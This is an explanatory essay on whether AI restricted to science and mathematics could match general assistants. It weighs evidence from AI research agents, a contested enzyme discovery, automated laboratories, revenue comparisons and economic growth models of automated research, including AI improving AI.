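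The agents failed on judgment. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the original researchers' first approaches, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few possible warning signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "huge leap".

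The agents also made poor use of good criticism. A second AI reviewed their drafts on request, raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred answers to the questions, knew that an AI had written the work. But the failures were obvious. For instance, both papers broke the conference's page limit. A repeat of one experiment, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

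Agents built on the same model did much better in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's safety experiments, but those agents were given a score to raise, while the agents in this study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies requires making that decision.

This result poses a problem for both sides of the argument about restriction. The agents ran on a general model that had learned a great deal about people, yet they lacked good research judgment. A STEM AI would need the same judgment, which might be harder for it to learn because a strict filter would remove many of the arguments between scientists that show what counts as convincing.

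### The disputed enzyme

An example from biology is more successful, though its success is contested. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude agents, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method.

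Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and filed a report. Anthropic said such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

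Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. His team had studied the enzymes for four years, and he had shared drafts and analyses with Claude through his private account. He suggested this material might have reached Claude's training data, but thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search more than the announcement implied. Anthropic denied training on users' transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

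Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and two groups can find the same thing independently. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people credited with the research are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He thinks AI is very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

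If Finkelstein and Mestre are right, the episode is weaker evidence for autonomous research but better evidence for restricted AI, because experts could also direct a system that knew only biology. The experts would have to define "interesting" more precisely, perhaps as an enzyme unlike any known family that is next to an unexplained DNA pattern. The system would still need the published literature to tell what was new, and even then it would have missed Mestre's unpublished work.

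Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and the finding has not been peer reviewed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Anthropic is investigating the system in its own laboratory, where human scientists do all the work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Most of that work still remained after the agents' 21 hours.

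### Automated laboratories

Robots could eventually take over some of the laboratory work. They do best where each experiment repeats the same few steps. In protein design, for example, a laboratory can make many designs and run the same binding test on each. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. A laboratory that can test hundreds of designs cheaply can tolerate many failures, so automated testing complements good design.

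A laboratory can automate the manual work of an experiment and still need experts to analyze the results. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixed and heated powders to make new inorganic materials, then identified the products from X-ray measurements. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that none of the products was new. They said the error arose mainly because the software had misidentified the products.

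Biology often requires work that is less repetitive than this. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Insilico has robotic laboratories too, and has used one to study how blocking TNIK affects ageing cells. But its final trial of rentosertib is a conventional one, with doctors, patients and placebos.

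### What people can supply

Supporters of restricted AI can reply that people could keep running experiments, recruiting patients and dealing with regulators, as they do now, while a restricted system supplied better ideas. Hubinger's argument for STEM AI requires large scientific gains, but it doesn't require laboratories to run without people.

The time saved on a single drug also understates what such a system could contribute, because most drugs that enter trials fail. According to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI cites, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 33% of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass the third, so only 6% or 7% get through all three. If better choices of target doubled the success rate in the second phase, that share would rise to about 13%, and companies would need to start only half as many drugs for each one that succeeded, even if every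 trial took as long as before.

There is not yet enough evidence that AI improves these odds. Rentosertib's result comes from small groups, and zasocitinib is a single drug that only partly depended on AI. Producing more candidates at the same success rate would help less than raising that rate, because every candidate needs its own trials. Insilico Medicine lists 31 candidate drugs, 13 of which have permission for human trials. Anthropic has announced a drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, but R&D World notes that one of its leaders did not say what would happen to promising candidates when they were ready for trials.

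Erdil and Barnett point out that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without causing an explosion of progress. When one step becomes faster, researchers spend more of their time on the others. How much this would limit economic growth depends on how easily AI reasoning can replace the scarcer inputs.

The scarcest input varies by field. In mathematics it is proof checking, and restricting AI would do little harm there because checking proofs in Lean requires no knowledge of people. In AI research, the agents mainly lacked judgment about what to try and when to stop, and general models have not yet supplied it. In medicine, trials are the slowest step. A general system could help with recruitment, paperwork and management, but it would still have to wait for patients to respond to treatment.

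## Revenue and adoption of science products and of general assistants

Research depends on patients, trials and laboratories, which limits how much of it any AI can take over, but drug companies and universities might still pay well for the part it can do. Sales figures are one way to check whether they do. By late 2026 customers were spending more than $100 billion a year on general assistants, and several companies that sell AI for science had published financial accounts.

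Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Outside accountants have audited some, companies reported others without an audit, and many come only from unnamed sources in news reports. Most of the recent figures are also run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion of revenue in October has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it takes in nothing in November.

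### What general assistants earn

Anthropic's figures are the more reliable because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus. *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the figures for part of a year. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) gives revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a company filing for a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October.

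OpenAI is still private, and reports of its revenue conflict. In late September, Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. A month later, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and expected $70 billion by year-end, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

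OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the lower number. The company took in $10 billion from July to September, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At an annualized rate of $70 billion, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is an annualized rate of only $25 billion, but OpenAI was already reported to be above $40 billion in August. A September rate of $50 billion fits much better. The $70 billion may have been the year-end forecast.

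Together the two companies have a run rate of about $131 billion. The sum is rough because they count some sales differently. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only what is left after the cloud company takes its share. The paper also cites an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, so the $131 billion leaves out a good deal of general-purpose AI revenue.

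Growth has been very fast but may be slowing. By You and Bye's count, the two companies' combined revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It then took about three months to grow another 25%.

Customers do not yet pay the full cost of what they use. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Much of that spending probably goes toward future models. Anthropic is closer to covering its costs, and earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing that quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). If investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, it would have to raise prices or cut spending, and it might lose some customers.

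### What people use assistants for

OpenAI told investors in November that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, is the most detailed study of what people do with the product. The team, mostly from OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts only, held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by purpose, so no person read them. By the end of the period, practical guidance, such as tutoring or exercise advice, made up about 29% of messages, while writing and looking up information made up about 24% each. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages in the sample and mathematical calculation for about 3%. By June 2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

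On this evidence, a system limited to science, mathematics and code would be of little use to most people who use ChatGPT at home. But the number of messages they send is a poor measure of revenue, because most of these users pay nothing and most of the rest pay a flat fee however much they write.

The *Anthropic Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, matches conversations to the tasks in O\*NET, the US survey of occupations. In its September 2025 report, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations on Claude's website. Educational tasks made up about 12%, and tasks from the life, physical and social sciences about 7%. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the share of use for computing and mathematics was higher, at 44%, and most of it was programming.

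Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for each token its models process, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A coding agent that works through a large program for an hour may use as many tokens as a person uses in months of chatting. Programming can therefore account for a large share of spending on AI even when it is a small share of requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both selling more AI for office work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude for software and office tasks. In October OpenAI introduced a cheaper model for jobs such as processing invoices and entering data, and it has a version of ChatGPT for investment banks. It has also started to sell advertising in ChatGPT and offers companies agents that talk to prospective customers. Advertising and sales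 are among the clearest examples of business that a company would give up by restricting its AI to science and mathematics. PYMNTS notes that results from OpenAI's advertising business are unclear.

### What science products earn

Companies that apply AI to science get money from software sales, drug company partnerships and investors, and headlines often mix these together. Drug companies make some payments at the start of a partnership and others, called milestones, only if a project reaches an agreed point such as a clinical trial. Money raised from investors shows what they expect but is not revenue.

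Schrödinger, a US company that simulates how molecules behave, comes closest to an ordinary software seller. In 2024, its revenue was about $180 million from software and $27 million from drug discovery. Its simulations are based largely on physics, and the software doesn't need knowledge of people to be useful to customers. Recursion, which uses robots and machine learning to test possible drugs on cells, had revenue of about $59 million that year, nearly all from partners, and lost about $464 million. Insilico, the developer of rentosertib, had revenue of about $86 million, mostly from licensing its drug candidates and working on partners' projects.

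The announced value of a partnership can far exceed the revenue it guarantees. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis potentially worth nearly $3 billion. The drug companies agreed to pay $82.5 million upfront, less than 3% of the total. The remaining $2.9 billion depends on milestones that Isomorphic may never reach.

Newer companies' money comes mostly from investors. Periodic Labs, which wants AI to run experiments on new materials, started in 2025 with $300 million. Lila Sciences, which is building automated laboratories for several sciences, had raised about $550 million by October of that year, and Isomorphic raised $600 million that spring. Periodic and Lila both use language models, so some of this money is funding AI that includes knowledge about people.

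The large laboratories offer science products too. Anthropic introduced Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, and OpenAI released Prism, a free program for writing scientific papers, in January 2026. Both run on general models, and any revenue from them is included in the companies' total revenue.

| Company | Amount | Kind of money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion in 2025 | Sales | Audited |
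| Anthropic | $81 billion a year, end of October 2026 | Sales, as a run rate | Company-stated |
| OpenAI | $50 billion a year, end of November 2026 | Sales, as a run rate | Unnamed sources |
| Schrödinger | $207 million in 2024 | Mostly software sales | Audited |
| Insilico | $86 million in 2024 | Mostly licences and partnerships | Audited |
| Recursion | $59 million in 2024 | Mostly payments from partners | Audited |
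| Isomorphic Labs | $82.5 million in 2024 | Payments at the start of two partnerships | Company-stated |
| Isomorphic Labs | Up to $2.9 billion | Milestones, not yet earned | Company-stated |
| Isomorphic, Periodic and Lila | $1.45 billion in 2025 | Investors' money | Company-stated |

The four science companies took in about $435 million in 2024, excluding unearned milestones and investors' money. The $131 billion figure is about 300 times as large.

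That comparison is unfair to science, because the science figures are two years older and cover only four companies. If the four had since tripled their revenue, the ratio would still be about 100 to 1. If the whole market for scientific AI were ten times what they earned in 2024, it would be about 30 to 1. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That share of its $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months is about $2 billion, more than four times what the four science companies earned in 2024.

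Most of this gap is recent. At the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $6.5 billion, about 15 times the science companies' 2024 revenue. General assistants have grown about twentyfold since then. Because the ratio has changed so much in two years, it is a weak guide to customer demand ten years from now.

### Counting programming as part of the restricted domain

The ratio of 300 to 1 includes all programming in general work. But software may be the easiest product for a restricted system to sell, because whether a program passes its tests does not depend on what the system knows about people.

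Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much of their revenue comes from programming. The firmest figure is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had a revenue run rate of over $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* reports that the company's total run rate was then $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18%. Programming's total share is probably higher, because this figure excludes customers who use Claude through other companies' coding tools.

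Higher estimates are less reliable. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that coding makes up 51% of businesses' use of generative AI, but this measures use rather than spending. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* says much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding but gives no percentage.

Let G be the revenue of general assistants, S the revenue of science companies, and c the share of G that comes from programming. If programming belongs to the restricted domain, the ratio of general to restricted revenue is

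(1 − c)G / (cG + S)

If programming brings in 18% of Anthropic's revenue and none of OpenAI's, the restricted domain brings in about $15 billion a year and everything else $116 billion, or about 8 times as much. If programming brings in half of Anthropic's revenue and a tenth of OpenAI's, which seems more realistic, everything else brings in a little under twice as much as the restricted domain. If programming brings in half of both companies' revenue, the two amounts are equal.

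Counting programming as part of restricted AI therefore changes the ratio of general to restricted AI revenue from about 300 to 1 to somewhere between 8 to 1 and 1 to 1. Once programming is included, revenue from science itself hardly affects the ratio. People could use the same revenue figures to argue either that customers don't want restricted AI or that they want it nearly as much as general AI.

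This also complicates Erdil and Barnett's argument that revenue will follow wages. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024, with a mean wage of about $145,000, so they earned a little over 2% of all US wages. If a third of assistants' revenue comes from programming, its share of spending on assistants is about fifteen times its share of wages. Early revenue seems to have gone where AI works best and where people can check its output easily. Formal mathematics has the same advantages as programming, but far fewer employers pay for it.

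The programming figures are still too high as an estimate of what a restricted system could earn, because customers rarely give a coding agent an exact specification. If only a third of the programming revenue in the middle estimate comes from work with precise requirements, that leaves about $15 billion, and a ratio of about 7 to 1.

Even $15 billion a year would change the economics of a STEM AI, because a system that cost $1 billion to train would need only a small part of the market for precisely specified code to recover its costs. But it would have to win those customers from general coding agents, and a firm that also has vague requests would probably prefer one agent for both kinds of work. Adding programming would also give up some of the safety that the restriction was meant to provide, since a system that writes excellent code could find weaknesses in other people's software.

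Programming's share may also fall. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products could be nearing saturation, which would help explain the company's slower growth in the third quarter. You and Bye think the rapid growth in 2026 may have come from coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness. If so, the next large increase in revenue might come from office work, and the ratio would move back toward general assistants. It is too early to tell, because one slower quarter could have many causes.

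### Why science sales may understate demand

Low sales would be strong evidence against scientific AI only if valuable scientific AI would already have sold well, which is doubtful for several reasons.

Drugs take a long time to reach patients, so rentosertib could have earned nothing from patients by 2026 whether it later becomes a great commercial success or fails.

Sales figures can also leave out income from a successful drug. Schrödinger helped Nimbus discover zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill. Takeda paid Nimbus $4 billion for it in 2023, with up to $2 billion more if it sells well. Schrödinger received about $147 million from the deal, nearly 4% of the first payment, because it owned part of Nimbus. It recorded this as an investment gain, so its software sales don't include it. This one drug was worth more than nine times what the four science companies took in during 2024, but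 it was unusually promising, and most candidates are worth far less.

Investors can pay now for profits that will come later, so their spending gives some idea of how much of the gap in customer spending is due to delay. They put $1.45 billion into Isomorphic, Periodic and Lila in 2025. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 56 times as much, when it listed its shares in November 2026. The gap in investment is about a fifth of the gap in customer spending, which suggests that delay explains some of the latter but not all of it. However, investors consider only the profits a company can keep, not the rest of a discovery's value.

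### AlphaFold and free release

Sales are also low because some of the best scientific AI is free. AlphaFold, one of the most widely used scientific AI systems, has more than 3 million users, and its database of predicted structures has always been free for companies as well as universities. Sales figures therefore understate how widely scientific AI is used.

If Google DeepMind had charged $1,000 a year for AlphaFold and a third of those 3 million researchers had paid, AlphaFold would have earned $1 billion a year, more than twice the four science companies' combined revenue. Counting that as science revenue would reduce the ratio from 300 to 1 to about 90 to 1. The true effect might be smaller, because many of the researchers may have looked up only one or two proteins.

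Revenue also understates demand for general assistants. About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying, roughly 360 times the number who have ever used AlphaFold, so counting free use would not obviously favour science products. These numbers do not measure benefit, however, since an hour of a biologist's work with AlphaFold may be worth far more than an hour of casual questions.

DeepMind also shared its work less freely once there was more money to make. In 2024 it released AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with drugs and other molecules. Outside researchers could use it for free, but only for non-commercial work, while Isomorphic used it to design drugs. The restriction suggests that DeepMind saw commercial value in the newer system and expected to make more from drugs than from selling access to the model.

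Spillovers also hold down science revenue, but companies that sell assistants keep only part of the value they create too. If science companies kept 2% of that value and assistant companies kept 10%, the 300 to 1 ratio in revenue would be a 60 to 1 ratio in value created. The value created would be equal only if assistant companies kept a share 300 times as large as science companies did, so spillovers are very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

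### Scientists who buy general assistants

The revenue of general assistants may already reflect much of the demand for scientific AI. A chemist who asks Claude to explain a reaction, or a physicist who uses ChatGPT to check a calculation, adds to the sales of a general AI company, not a specialist one.

If spending matched the 7% of Claude conversations that involved scientific tasks in 2025, scientists would account for about $9 billion of the $131 billion, roughly 20 times the revenue of the four science companies. The ratio of other revenue to science revenue would be about 13 to 1, close to what the wage bill implies for research. The estimate is rough because the 7% includes social science, some of the users were probably students, and website conversations are a poor guide to what businesses pay. But even if scientific work made up only 1% of assistants' revenue, it would bring in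 $1.3 billion, three times as much as the four science companies.

Scientists therefore seem to want AI much more than the specialists' sales suggest. This demand suggests that scientific AI is valuable, but a restricted system would be harder to sell because scientists are meeting much of the demand with general models. They also need help with work outside science. A biologist who uses an assistant to analyse data may also use it to answer a reviewer, write to a supplier or plan a student's project. A science-only system would do only the data analysis, so she would probably keep her general assistant. She would pay for a second system only if it were enough better at the science to justify the extra cost.

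## Whether automating research alone could transform economic growth

Weak sales would matter less if a science-only AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, because a government that expected such growth could pay for the system. Most economists who study this question consider AI that takes over research completely, without asking whether it has learned about people. Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a restricted system could do than to a forecast.

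### What research has contributed so far

Epoch AI starts from growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. US labour productivity, the output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, an increase in the equipment available to each worker.

| Source of growth in US labour productivity | Percentage points a year |
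|---|---|
| Capital deepening | About 0.95 |
| Research paid for by private firms | 0.2 |
| Publicly funded research | 0.2 |
| Better management, learning by doing, the spread of existing knowledge and other causes | About 0.55 |
| Total | 1.9 |

Research therefore explains about 0.4 of the 1.9 points. The US also spends less on private research (about $1 trillion a year) than on capital investment (about $5 trillion). Epoch AI concludes that people in the AI industry expect too much from research and too little from ordinary investment and work.

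However, this accounting probably understates research's contribution, because some capital deepening happens only as a result of research. When a discovery makes factories more productive, it becomes worthwhile to build more of them. In the standard growth model, with labour's share of output at 0.6, each point of growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined labour and capital) eventually raises growth in output per worker by about 1.7 points. On that basis, research accounts for nearly 0.7 of the 1.9 points, or about a third.

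Past growth also depended on how much research people could do, which AI could change. Even Epoch AI's sceptical estimate is that automating all research would probably add "at least a few percentage points" to annual growth. If that means three points, output per worker would double in under 15 years instead of 37. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the steam engine added 0.2 points a year to British productivity growth for 20 years and 0.38 points for the next 20. Three points would be about eight times the higher figure.

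Economists who write about "explosive" growth usually mean 20% or 30% a year. At 30%, an economy doubles in under three years.

### A model of research and growth

How far AI could speed up growth depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = δ × S<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is productivity, S is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research can be divided among many people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as productivity rises.

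For growth to stay constant, S<sup>λ</sup> has to rise exactly as fast as A<sup>β</sup>. The steady growth rate is therefore

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of S

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists estimated in 2020 that β is about 3.1 for the US economy if λ is 1. On this estimate, research has to increase about 8.6-fold each time productivity doubles to sustain the same growth rate. Total factor productivity has grown by about 0.8% a year since 1988, and maintaining that rate would require research to grow by 2.5% a year.

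If AI allowed research to expand by 25% a year indefinitely, productivity growth would approach 25 / 3.1, or about 8% a year. Starting from 0.8%, it would reach 4% after about nine years and 7% after about sixteen.

Research could expand quickly because AI researchers run on chips, and companies can make chips much faster than countries can train scientists. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the supply of chips has been doubling every ten months. Five more years at that rate would bring the number of virtual researchers to 640 million. Together with the existing human researchers, they would make a research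 workforce 65 times today's, which in Jones's model would eventually raise productivity nearly fourfold.

The doubling could not continue forever, because the chips have to be built. Trammell and Korinek therefore ask whether the process could sustain itself. Better technology makes the economy richer, a richer economy builds more machines, and the machines do more research. If λ is 1, doubling productivity in this way doubles the amount of research, but on Bloom's estimate the economy would need 8.6 times as much to keep growing at the same rate, so growth would slow again. Growth would keep accelerating only if λ were larger than β, and on Bloom's estimate λ is only about a third of β.

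Even if automating research did not cause explosive growth, it would raise long-run productivity growth somewhat. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the rate would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, productivity would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Nearly all the benefit would come from a burst of growth before productivity settled at that rate, while the computing power used for research was increasing rapidly.

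Estimates based on human researchers may be too pessimistic about AI. As more people go into research, their average ability may fall, but a company can run any number of copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that correcting for this decline raises the ratio of λ to β from a third to three-fifths, which is still too low for an explosion. A large AI system might also combine more ideas at once than a human brain can hold, which could raise the ratio further, but nobody has measured this effect.

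Faster research could also weaken the incentive to pay for it. Inventors profit from an invention until a rival replaces it, and if AI helps rivals replace it within months, few firms will invest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe a model in which automating one of two stages of research slows growth for this reason. The problem is less serious for government-funded research, since governments don't need to recover the cost through sales.

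### When equipment runs short

So far, S has stood for all the inputs to research. AI would supply the thinking, but research also requires laboratories, materials and experiments. If thinking becomes abundant and the other inputs do not, the effect on research output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output.

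As an illustration, suppose thinking accounts for 0.6 of research input and equipment for 0.4, and that the elasticity, σ, is 0.7. Economists commonly combine two such inputs as

S = (0.6 × T<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.4 × E<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

T and E are the amounts of thinking and equipment relative to today's. With σ at 0.7, ρ is about −0.43, so the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. If equipment stays at today's level, S cannot exceed 0.4<sup>1/ρ</sup>, about 8.5 times its present level, even with unlimited thinking.

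Putting that increase into Jones's model, with λ at 1, β at 3.1 and equipment growing as before, gives the following path.

| Years after thinking becomes unlimited | Productivity growth a year | Productivity compared with its former path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 3.6% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 2.6% | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 1.7% | 1.6 times |
| 50 | 1.1% | 1.8 times |
| Eventually | 0.8% | 2.0 times |

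The growth rate jumps by a factor of 8.5, then falls as the easier ideas run out. Over the first decade, it averages about three percentage points a year more than before, which fits Epoch AI's "at least a few percentage points". The final doubling equals 87 years of growth at the recent rate. Such a change would transform people's lives, but growth would not keep accelerating.

These numbers are not a forecast. The share of 0.6 is roughly labour's share in the whole economy and was not measured for research. The elasticity of 0.7 is Oberfield and Raval's estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which Epoch AI uses because it knows of no good estimate for AI research. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity chosen.

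| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply research | Eventual productivity compared with its former path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 8.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.9 | About 3,800 times | About 14 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Even if the ceiling on research output is high, it may be out of reach in practice. At an elasticity of 0.9, a thousand times as much thinking would produce only about 33 times as much research. The elasticity probably also differs between fields, since mathematicians need little besides thinking and checking, while a drug trial can require a year of treatment that no amount of thinking can replace.

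A restricted system would have a lower ceiling than a general one because it could not do all the thinking. If people still had to do half the thinking, AI's share of research input would be 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited AI would then multiply research by only 2.3, and productivity would be about 30% above its former path. This assumes that people could not hand their half to the AI, which might be true of persuading a patient to join a trial but is less likely for routine planning.

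Aghion, Jones and Jones apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. As machines take over more tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which limit output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces steady growth of about 2% a year. This helps explain how growth could stay roughly constant through more than a century of automation.

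In later work Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and AI provides an unlimited supply of something that now accounts for 2% of output, total output rises by only about 2%. If that share were a third, output would rise by half. On this reasoning, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them, which counts against a system that excels at only a few.

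Bottlenecks can also be temporary. If a lack of robots slows research, researchers can work on better robots, and AI may take over the slow tasks before they hold anything back for long. The dispute over bottlenecks is therefore largely about how fast AI could remove them.

### Machines that make more machines

Trammell and Korinek are more confident that growth would accelerate if AI automated production, even if it did no research. Today, a country that builds more machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If machines could also do that work, including building more machines, the shortage would disappear.

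Natural resources would still be limited, but they account for less than 5% of output. In a model where machines do all the work and resources account for 5% of income, output grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times when machines account for a third of income. With technology improving at the recent rate of 0.8% a year, annual output growth would rise from 1.2% to 16%.

This argument supports Epoch AI's position better than the wage comparison does, because it concerns growth and does not depend on what companies can charge. A STEM AI could not take over all production, since nursing, teaching and sales require knowledge of people, but it might design robots that could do much of the rest, such as mining, farming and making machinery. Trammell and Korinek think automated research could matter most by shortening the time until machines can replace people in production.

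Forecasts for the next few years are lower because adoption takes time. Inference Magazine modelled how quickly firms might hand cognitive work to AI and estimated that this would add between 3% and 9% a year to economic growth, probably near the lower end. It notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the US until 1920. The forecast dates from early 2025, before the recent surge in AI revenue, so it may underestimate how fast firms would start using AI. Most of that growth would come from office work that a science-only system could not do.

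### AI that improves AI

The strongest argument for explosive growth concerns research on AI itself. Finding new ideas has become harder in computing too, but much more slowly than elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek report that the research workforce behind semiconductors has grown a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which implies a ratio of λ to β of about 5. For software, the ratio seems to be above 1.

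A ratio above 1 matters because more efficient software lets the same chips run more virtual researchers. If the ratio is 1.5, doubling the research effort leads to 1.5 doublings of efficiency, which add 1.5 doublings to the research effort, and each round is larger than the last. If the ratio is 0.5, the later rounds add half a doubling, then a quarter, then an eighth, for a total of only one doubling.

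Forethought, a research group, estimates the chance that each of three such loops would be enough on its own to keep AI progress accelerating: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production, the most likely of the three, requires AI and robots to run factories, which goes well beyond research.

In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), better software speeds up research on hardware and other technology, and higher output funds still more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, AI does all software research and automates only 5% of the work in other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, a point at which output becomes infinite.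 Since no real economy could do that, the result is better read as a sign that growth would become very fast until something outside the model stopped it. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

Epoch AI doubts that software research could outpace everything else. It once estimated that if researchers' effort were the only input, runaway software improvement would be about as likely as not. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and their software and computing power have both improved by a factor of three or four a year. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 0.7, Epoch AI expects the acceleration to stop before efficiency improves tenfold. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Barnett, one of the analysis's two authors, still sees "data and compute bottlenecks."

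Inference Magazine quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the programme about five times faster. Virtual researchers would also compete with experiments for chips. Inference Magazine argues that if a company's virtual researchers had no better ideas than its human ones, it should run none of them and use the chips for experiments instead.

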